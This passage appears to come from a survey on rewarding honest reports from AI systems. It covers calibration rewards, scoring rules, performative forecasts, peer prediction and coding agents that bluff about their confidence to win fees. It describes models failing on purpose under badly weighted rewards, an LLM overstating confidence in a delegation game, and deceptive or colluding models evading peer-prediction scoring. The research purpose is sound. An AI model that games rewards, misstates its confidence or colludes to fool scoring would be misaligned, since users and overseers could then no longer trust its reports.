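Wu and colleagues used their methods to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They then measured how much this model and GPT-5 each improved their ratio of right to wrong answers by abstaining when unsure. On a hard mathematics test, the small model improved by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale and GPT-5 by 0.207. This measure compares each model with its own performance when it always answers, so the larger improvement doesn't mean that the small model knew more mathematics.

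### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with the same combination. Their reward is

R = x − (q − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At first sight, this seems to invite a trick. A model could give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and have no squared error at all.

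The correctness term is just large enough to prevent this. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected score is p², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.25, one with a 30% chance has 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer has 0.

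The logarithmic score lacks this property. An answer with an even chance of being right gets 0.5 for correctness on average and loses 0.693 on the score, for a total of about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets 0. Giving a wrong answer on purpose therefore gets a higher total than an honest attempt unless the chance of being right is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues used a small game to test whether a model would learn to give invalid answers with a confidence of 0. The model is shown up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, and can either predict the next draw or enter an invalid answer. A model trained on correctness and squared error correctly predicted 34.4% of the draws. A model trained on correctness and the logarithmic score entered the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time and got none right.

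In the main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on the ordinary questions and on six unfamiliar tasks, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks: calibration error |
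|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Squared error alone | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Adding a squared-error penalty to the correctness reward almost eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar tasks, training for correctness alone left the model worse calibrated than before, while the combined reward roughly halved the original error. The remaining error of 0.21 is large, since it means the stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

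The last row shows that calibration can be misleading on its own. The model trained only on squared error learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. The logarithmic reward did not cause a similar collapse on HotpotQA, although it gave the model an incentive to fail on purpose.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues took the model trained only for correctness and told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without this analysis. The size of the gain depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the error was 0.23 with the combined reward and 0.36 with the reward for correctness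 alone.

### Keeping the answer out of the reward

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to fix the answer before scoring starts. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), a model first answers a question and then, in a separate step, states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. A capped logarithmic score rewards the stated confidence based on whether the answer was right. Training adjusts only the confidence step, so it doesn't encourage the model to answer badly.

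Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to common-sense questions, where it rose slightly from 0.282 to 0.293.

They argue that calibration error understates the progress on the common-sense questions, because a model that always states the same moderate confidence can look well calibrated without helping anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They therefore also measured how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. This rate rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on the common-sense questions and from 0.59 to 0.86 on trivia.

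Holding the answer fixed during training protects accuracy but gives the model no reason to improve it. It may also weaken calibration. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and used squared error to train only its analysis and confidence. Its calibration error was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 when they trained for correctness and calibration together.

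### When failing on purpose pays

A designer who wants better calibration might be tempted to give the squared error more weight. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when this is safe. They consider any reward that pays f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A model cannot gain by answering badly or misstating its confidence if three conditions hold:

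1. f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q at every confidence between 0 and 1.
2. This common value is never positive.
3. As q approaches 0, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition follows from requiring that honest reporting earn the highest expected reward. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for reporting confidence q is p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q), and the slope of this expression with respect to q must be zero at q = p. The second condition makes that point a maximum and also means that reporting more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.

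The third condition creates an incentive to answer correctly. When a model reports its confidence honestly, a small increase in its chance of being right changes its expected reward at a rate of f − g, the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. This difference is smallest near q = 0, so if it isn't negative there, an answer more likely to be right never reduces the expected reward.

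If k is the weight on the squared error, the reward is 1 − k(1 − q)² for a right answer and −kq² for a wrong one. At q = 0 these are 1 − k and 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. Damani and colleagues use k = 1. With k = 2, the average reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right. The logarithmic score fails the third condition at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches 0.

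Tan and colleagues then looked for deliberate failure in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed paragraphs, and compared its accuracy on questions of different difficulty.

| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
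| Correctness and squared error, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This is roughly what would happen if it gave up whenever it was likely to be wrong. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that such selective failure could go unnoticed if overall accuracy rose during training.

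On one set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, compared with 39% to 53% when only correctness was rewarded. On another set, k = 2 made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. Rewarding a model for failing on purpose therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so, and Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether it does.

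Designers who prefer the logarithmic score can reduce its weight and keep the stated confidence away from 0 and 1. With a weight of about 0.19, Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate failure. Meeting the three conditions removes the incentive to give wrong answers, but training can still go badly for other reasons. One reward that met them, a hybrid of the squared and logarithmic scores, gave only 33% accuracy on the easy problems in the first mathematics set, compared with 53% for a reward based on correctness alone.

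### What a calibrated sender can leave out

A model that answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 isn't lying and is perfectly calibrated, but if it could have given an answer with a 40% chance of being right, it has withheld something useful. Calibration also describes an average over many statements. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in every answer, but is right 90% of the time about sport and 50% about medicine. With equal numbers of questions on each, its calibration error is zero, but anyone who trusts its stated confidence on medicine will be overconfident. If the model could tell the two subjects apart, a proper score would penalise it for not doing so, since stating 90% for sport and 50% for medicine would lower its average squared error by 0.04.

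Even a proper score covers only the statement that the designer checks, so a professor could report an honest 90% and still support it with an invented prize. Damani and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their mathematics experiments. The reward covered the answer and the confidence but not the content of the written analysis, and the analyses stayed generic, often unconnected to particular steps in the solution. The researchers had to train the model on better examples first to get more specific ones.

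Designers can score more of what a sender writes. Wu and colleagues trained their model to mark the individual steps of a solution that it was unsure about. They had no labels for the steps, so they trained it using only the correctness of the final answer. On the same logarithmic scale as before, marking doubtful steps improved the ratio of right to wrong claims by 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small model achieved a much larger improvement, 0.806, by withholding whole answers.

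A single answer can also leave out the alternatives. A doctor who reads "tuberculosis, 40%" doesn't learn what the other 60% consists of. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers, each with its own confidence, and applied the squared error to all of them. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each. On a set of medical cases, three answers from this model scored 0.77 for coverage of the correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first answer was less accurate, at 43% compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

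Longer lists still contain only answers to the question somebody asked. If the employer asks only whether the candidate is strong, the professor can report an accurate probability and earn the best possible score without mentioning that the candidate plans to leave after a month.

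## When the sender has a stake in the decision its report informs

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the professor cares about nothing but the score. In the letter game, the professor also gains from a hire, so if the employer uses the report to decide whether to hire, the professor can gain more by inflating the number than by reporting it accurately.

### Why a larger penalty is never quite enough

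Suppose the professor believes that a candidate is strong with probability p and reports r. The employer hires if r is at least 1/2, its break-even point. The professor gains 1 from a hire and later loses k(r − x)², where x is 1 if the candidate was strong and 0 if not. Assume for now that somebody always finds out x, even for rejected candidates.

Reporting r instead of p raises the expected penalty by k(r − p)². If p is at least 1/2, an honest report already gets the candidate hired. If p is below 1/2, the cheapest way to get a hire is to report exactly 1/2, which adds k(1/2 − p)² to the penalty and gains 1. Honesty is therefore best only if

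k(1/2 − p)² ≥ 1.

With k = 100, a false report about a 45% candidate loses the professor 0.25 and gains 1, so the professor lies, as for every p between 0.4 and 0.5. Raising k narrows this range, but no finite k eliminates it, because just below the threshold the lie needed is so small that the professor loses less than 1 by telling it.

| k | Values of p that the professor misreports | Employer's largest average loss on such a hire |
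|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 to 0.5 | 0.02 |

The remaining lies do limited harm because they concern candidates the employer is nearly indifferent about. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the employer would lose an average of 0.01 per candidate at k = 100. The loss would be larger if most candidates were close to the threshold.

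### Moving the bar or cancelling the stake

An employer who knows the size of the professor's stake can correct for the lies. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this set-up with an AI system in place of the professor. The system reports its confidence that an action will succeed. It is scored on the report's accuracy, but it also gains from being allowed to act.

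Their solution is to raise the hiring threshold. With k = 100, the employer announces that it will hire only at reports of 0.6 or more. A professor who claims 0.6 for a 50% candidate loses 100 × 0.1² = 1, exactly what a hire is worth to the professor. The loss is larger for weaker candidates and smaller for stronger ones, so the professor gains from exaggerating to 0.6 only when the candidate is above 50%, and the employer hires exactly the candidates it should. In general, the threshold is 1/2 + √(1/k), whatever the mix of candidates. This works only if k is at least 4, because with a smaller k the professor would lose less by claiming certainty for a 50% candidate than the hire is worth.

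The reports are still false, since every candidate between 0.5 and 0.6 gets a report of 0.6. The employer could get more useful numbers by hiring with probability r. The professor's best report is then p + 1/(2k), or p + 0.005 at k = 100, and readers can subtract the 0.005 (except at the top of the scale, where reports cannot exceed 1). But the employer would then hire candidates with p = 0.3 about three times in ten. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the employer's best hiring rule gives the professor a reason to misreport.

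A designer who controls the professor's reward can remove the conflict. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes subtracting from the score whatever the expert gains from the decision. In the professor's case, the designer deducts 1 for every hire. This leaves only the penalty, so any positive k makes honesty best. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision.

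The deduction has to equal the professor's stake. If the designer deducts 0.9 instead of 1, the professor still gains 0.1 from a hire and, at k = 100, misreports candidates between about 0.47 and 0.5. If the deduction is too large, the professor understates candidates just above 1/2. Boutilier also considers keeping the decision rule secret, but this weakens the incentive to lie without removing it, since the expert can still guess the threshold.

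A human expert may also refuse to take part. The employer might have to pay a professor more than the advice is worth to leave them at least as well off as if their candidate were sure to be hired. Refusal matters less when training an artificial agent, because the designer can choose the reward without paying anyone. A stake outside the training reward is a harder problem, because the designer may not be able to measure or deduct it.

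### Forecasts that change the event

Even a forecaster with no outside stake can gain from dishonesty if the forecast affects what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without that assumption. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability r of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability after publication is

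f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

An honest forecast is a fixed point, a number that is still correct after people react to it. The fixed points in this example are 10%, 60% and 90%.

An AI that minimises its expected squared error forecasts 100% instead of any of them. That forecast makes the real probability 94.6% and gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. The AI therefore does better by overstating the danger and helping to cause a run that an honest forecast would probably have avoided.

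Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper score, not just squared error, can reward a dishonest forecast in some situation, even when only one forecast would be honest. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose there are two outcomes, the forecast is scored by squared error, and raising it by one percentage point raises the true probability by α points. The report with the best expected score is then off by at most α/2, so an α of 0.2 can produce an error of up to ten percentage points.

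For forecasts with two outcomes, a score can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is limited. But under such a score, accuracy near a probability of 2/3 can matter exponentially more than accuracy near 1/2, so a model trained this way might predict poorly when the probability is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a two-outcome model and finds a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in that model.

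Changing the training procedure is more promising. The program can hold the event's probability fixed while it improves the forecast, then update that probability and repeat. Like a path-specific objective, this gives the forecaster no credit for changing the event. Under suitable conditions it leads to an honest forecast, but the starting point determines which one. In the bank example, training that starts at 50% settles at 10%, while training that starts at 70% settles at 90%. Both forecasts are honest, but the outcomes are very different for the bank's customers.

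### When nobody sees what the other choice would have brought

The threshold calculation depends on someone also checking the rejected candidates, but employers usually learn only about the people they hire. Suppose the professor is penalized only after a hire. At k = 100, an honest report about a 70% candidate gains 1 but incurs an average penalty of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, while a report below 1/2 incurs no penalty. The professor would therefore get the employer to reject everyone with less than about a 99% chance of being strong. With k below 4, the professor would instead recommend everyone. Honesty is at least as good as any lie only at k = 4.

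The problem remains even when the professor has no stake in who gets the job. Suppose the employer will hire either Ann, who has a 50% chance of being strong, or Bea, who has a 25% chance, and will score only the forecast for the person hired. If the professor reports both chances honestly, the employer hires Ann and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the professor instead puts Ann's chance at 20% and reports Bea's honestly, the employer hires Bea and the expected error falls to 0.19. The professor gets a better score by steering the employer towards the worse candidate, because her result is easier to predict.

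The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, the problem affects every score that treats all outcomes alike.

The decision-maker can avoid this by sometimes choosing at random. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives every action some chance of being taken and divides the score for the chosen action by that chance. If the employer hires Ann with probability 0.9 and Bea with probability 0.1, the forecast for Bea is scored only one time in ten, but its score is multiplied by ten. The professor's expected total score is the same as if the employer had tried both candidates, so the professor gains nothing by changing each candidate's odds of being hired.

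Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used scores of this kind in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, in simulations where several learning agents pooled their information to choose actions. A serious drawback is that the decision-maker must actually take actions that look bad, at least occasionally. If it takes them very rarely, a few scores must be multiplied by enormous factors, and Hudson points out that training then needs enormous amounts of data.

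The employer could instead ask only for a recommendation and pay the professor a share of the benefit. Chen and colleagues show that this can reveal the best action without any randomness. But the employer then has to put a value on every outcome and no longer learns the probabilities. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) also lists the option of scoring forecasts of a proxy that is visible whatever the decision. For example, an employer could give every candidate the same test and score the professor's predictions of the results.

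### Making two experts compete

Hudson keeps the forecasts and lets the employer always hire the candidate who looks best, but uses at least two experts. Each expert's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An expert no longer gains by steering the employer towards a predictable candidate, because that makes forecasting easier for the other experts too.

Suppose two professors both claim that Ann has a 20% chance, when her true chance is 50%. The employer hires Bea, both professors forecast her accurately, and both score 0. Either professor could do better by telling the truth about Ann. The employer goes by the more favourable forecast for each candidate, so Ann would be hired, and the honest professor's expected error would be lower than the other's by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that the employer hires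 the best candidate in every equilibrium, and that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee it.

The proof assumes that the experts all know the same true probabilities and care only about their scores. If both professors gained 1 from a hire, the threshold problem would return, because subtracting a rival's score does not cancel that gain.

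Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Ordinary training taught the networks to steer the decision. They became better at predicting the result of the chosen action but worse at predicting results across all eight, and the decision-maker's payoff stopped improving. With competitive training, both accuracy and the payoff kept rising. Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer. Competitive training worked better than training in which forecasts could not affect the decision, at least when the competing forecasts differed slightly.

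Honest forecasts can still leave out the outcome that matters, so *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends joint scoring to the choice of which outcomes to forecast. That choice is hard to check because a decision-maker who takes one action may never discover what they overlooked about the other actions.

### AI agents that want the work

A coding agent that earns a fee for each task has a similar reason to overstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay an agent a fee worth less than that effort to try it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. It keeps the fee even if it fails, and the user sees how well it does only if she delegates. She doesn't know in advance whether the agent is honest or how capable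 it is.

The game has two rounds, so an agent that bluffs about a hard task risks losing the next fee. Honest reporting is still not an equilibrium, because a user who expected honesty would blame bad luck for a failure that followed a confident report, and bluffing would not damage the agent's reputation.

How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation and its patience. Suppose one failure would cost it the next fee. If it gives weight δ to the present fee and 1 − δ to the next, and its chance of success on a hard task is q, it bluffs every time when

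δ > (1 − δ)(1 − q).

A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, but even a patient agent bluffs every time if its reputation could survive a failure. Agents may also hide their confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks most agents are strategic.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that it could not be mistaken about its ability. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and δ, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed 72% of the time where the theory predicted it always would. It apparently bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated the user's trust. It estimated a 68% chance that she would accept a confident report, when she was certain to accept it.

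In a further test, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions.

| | Asked directly | Playing the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence in right answers over wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model was already overconfident, and the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Its confidence also became less useful for telling which answers were right, and a user cannot correct that by subtracting a constant from every report.

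Arghal and colleagues used the bluffing rates from the first experiment to calculate that a user who took the reports literally would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to recover the rest. Both results come from one model playing a role with a simulated user, so they don't show what the model would learn if developers trained it on fees.

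The user in this model cannot change how the agent is paid. If she could, refunding the fee for failed tasks would not be enough, because the agent would still expect to gain from every task it had any chance of completing. Suppose success is worth 10 to her, doing the task herself costs 6 and the fee is 2. She should delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. An agent that keeps the fee but pays 5 for each failure breaks even at 60%, so in a single round it would expect to gain only from tasks she should delegate.

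## Scoring reports against other agents' reports

A proper scoring rule scores a report against an outcome, but sometimes the outcome is never observed. An employer who rejects a candidate, for example, may never learn whether that candidate was strong. Peer prediction uses another agent's report in place of the outcome. The employer asks two professors who know the candidate, and the designer rewards each report according to its statistical relation to the other. Assume for now that the professors receive no other reward.

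### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays each professor 1 when the two reports match and 0 when they don't. Two professors who call every candidate strong then always earn the maximum, and the employer learns nothing from their reports.

Rewarding agreement can also discourage a professor from honestly reporting an unusual opinion. Suppose both professors think a candidate is strong 10% of the time, both think the candidate is weak 60% of the time, and each is the only one with a favourable view 15% of the time. A professor who thinks the candidate is strong then has only a 0.1/0.25 = 40% chance that the other agrees, so calling the candidate weak is more likely to produce a match.

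Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this second problem in 2005. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) analyses their mechanism in detail. In the mechanism, the designer treats each report as a forecast of the other professor's report and scores it with a proper scoring rule. A report of "strong" counts as a forecast that the other professor has a 40% chance of saying "strong", and "weak" counts as a forecast of 20%. If the other professor is honest, an honest report earns the best expected score because it gives the accurate forecast.

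Honesty is now an equilibrium, but another equilibrium pays more. With squared error, two honest professors lose an average of 0.18 each. Two professors who always say "weak" each forecast a 20% chance of something that never happens, so they lose only 0.04 each. Neither would gain by switching to "strong", which would raise their loss to 0.16. Payments meant to encourage honesty could therefore give honest professors a reason to stop being honest. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others in which people told the truth less often under such payments than for a flat fee, although nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium.

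Kong and colleagues prove that, when there are two possible reports, a designer can usually choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. But the designer has to know beforehand how common each opinion is and how often two agents hold the same one.

### Subtracting the agreement that proves nothing

A designer with reports on several candidates can manage with less knowledge. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, introduced the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which extends an earlier one by Dasgupta and Ghosh. With two possible reports that tend to match, it works as follows:

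1. The designer secretly picks a candidate whom both professors have assessed and pays each professor 1 if their reports match.
2. The designer then takes one professor's report on a second candidate and the other's report on a third, and deducts 1 from each professor if those two reports match.

The deduction cancels the agreement that would occur even if the reports were unrelated to the candidates. Suppose each professor considers half the candidates strong, and their opinions match 80% of the time.

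| What the professors do | Reports match on the same candidate | Reports match on different candidates | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Both call everyone strong | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other calls everyone strong | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reverses every report | 20% | 50% | −0.3 (to each) |
| Both reverse every report | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |

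With more than two possible reports, the mechanism uses the difference

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that one professor observes i and the other j. It counts two reports as agreeing whenever Δ is positive, even if they aren't identical. This matters for grades. In a set of 325,523 assessments from online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that neighbouring grades often went together, so a 2 out of 5 from one student made a 3 from another more likely. If a designer paid only for identical grades, students could earn more by merging neighbouring grades into one. Under Correlated Agreement, no strategy pays more than honesty, and every strategy that ignores the work pays less. The designer needs to know only which values of Δ are positive, and can estimate this from a large number of tasks.

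### Reversed letters and shared shortcuts

Two professors who both reverse every report earn the same 0.3 as two honest ones, because their reports contain the same information. The payment depends only on how the reports relate to each other, so it cannot determine what the words mean to the employer.

Shnayder and colleagues think such reversals are unlikely in practice, since the agents would have to coordinate and would gain nothing over honesty. That holds only if the agents have no outside stake, as their model assumes, but the professors in the letter game do have one. Suppose both know exactly which third of the candidates is strong, each gains 1 per hire, and a trusting employer hires anyone whom either professor recommends. Honest letters earn each professor an average peer payment of 1 − 5/9 = 4/9 per candidate. Recommending everyone reduces this to 0 but adds 2/3 per candidate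 from extra hires, so a designer can deter it by multiplying the peer payment by more than 1.5. If both professors instead reverse every letter, they keep the full peer payment, and the employer hires the weak two-thirds instead of the strong third. Each professor then gains an extra 1/3 per candidate, however large the peer payment is.

An employer who knows that only one candidate in three is strong might become suspicious when the letters recommend two in three, but would have no such clue if strong and weak candidates were equally common. For the same reason, Kong and colleagues need one of the two opinions to be more common than the other.

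The professors could also coordinate on something irrelevant. Suppose they recommend every candidate whose surname starts with A to M, and this covers half the candidates. Their reports would always match on the same candidate and match half the time on different ones, so in the example from the table they would score 0.5 instead of 0.3. The mechanism's guarantee assumes that agents can tell tasks apart only by what they are supposed to observe. Copies of one language model might settle on such a shortcut without communicating.

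### The determinant measure

Correlated Agreement rewards mutual information, which is how much one report reveals about another. A suitable measure of mutual information never increases when an agent scrambles its reports. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) introduces such a measure, which a designer can estimate from a few tasks without knowing how the agents' opinions are related.

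Let a be the share of candidates whom both professors call strong, d the share whom both call weak, and b and c the shares on which they disagree in each direction. The determinant of this two-by-two table is

D = ad − bc.

For the honest professors in the example, D is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. A professor who changes how they report multiplies D by a number between −1 and 1. Reversing a random quarter of their reports multiplies it by 0.5, and giving everyone the same report multiplies it by 0.

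To calculate the payment, the designer splits the candidates into two groups, puts the counts of each pair of reports in a matrix for each group, and multiplies the two matrices' determinants. The groups are independent, so the expected payment is proportional to D². Honest reporting therefore earns a professor the highest expected payment whatever the other professor does, provided that each professor uses the same strategy for every candidate.

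In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) proved that, with two possible reports, no useful measure of dependence between agents' reports has an unbiased estimate from three tasks or fewer. With four or five tasks, the determinant is the only such measure that does, apart from rescaling. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of tasks because its formula is not a polynomial in the probabilities.

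Squaring D discards its sign, which is a drawback. If one professor reverses every report and the other stays honest, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. The liar earns as much as an honest professor would, whereas Correlated Agreement would pay the liar −0.3. A professor who gains from hires would therefore no longer need an accomplice to lie without losing payment.

### Peer Elicitation Games

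In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used determinant-based rewards to improve language models' judgements without telling them the correct answers. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered exam questions. Three models of about the same size, another copy of Qwen and two from DeepSeek, judged whether each answer was correct. For each batch of eight questions, the program calculated the judges' rewards and adjusted the probabilities of their verdicts over ten rounds, without retraining the models. The judges' majority vote then determined the final verdict on each answer.

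The four benchmarks were two sets of school science questions (ARC), a broad test of academic subjects (MMLU) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Benchmark | Majority vote before | Best single judge before | Majority vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.2% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.7% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 9.2% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

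The vote improved by 8 to 20 percentage points, but much of this came from the two DeepSeek models catching up with Qwen. On ARC-Challenge, for example, one DeepSeek model rose from 57% to 86%, while Qwen rose only from 83% to 85%. Compared with the best single judge, the vote gained between 1 and 8 points. The GPQA result is hard to interpret because random guessing among its four options would score 25%.

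The judges had no reason to lie, so the experiment tests whether the payments make judgements more accurate but provides little evidence about whether they deter deception. Chen and colleagues also assume that the models start and stay close to truthful, which rules out reversed reports.

### A small model that scores larger ones

The determinant works with a short list of possible reports, but two language models rarely write the same paragraph. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score written answers with the help of another model, which they call the expert. The expert estimates how likely participant B was to write the answer it wrote, first without seeing A's answer to the same question and then after reading it. A's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

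score = ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, A earns 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, A loses 0.69. The program repeats this for every pair of participants. The idea is that an honest, informative answer should help predict what other well-informed participants will write, and a false one should not.

For the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from 85 subjects, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of these answers to prefer the higher-scoring one. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the training didn't use the correct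 answers. Training on direct ratings of the answers worked less well, even when a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the ratings.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones when the participants were much larger than the scoring model. A judge that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the scoring model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable scoring model can work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

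Conversely, large experts can do badly. In one test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, so a designer who has a judge about as capable as the participants may do better to ask it for ratings. The subject also matters. Average scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics, with a correlation of 0.80, but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02).

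The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Everyone being honest is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff, though this doesn't prove that learning agents will reach it. A second theorem allows the priors to differ by a limited amount. If there are enough participants and experts, and their priors come from the same population, no agent can gain more than a small amount by lying.

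Both theorems cover only a single deceiver, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as a limitation. They tested groups of four participants with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers outscored the honest participants when they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three. The training experiment had only one deceiver among four participants, so it doesn't show what training would do if most participants were deceptive.

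### When honest models make the same mistake

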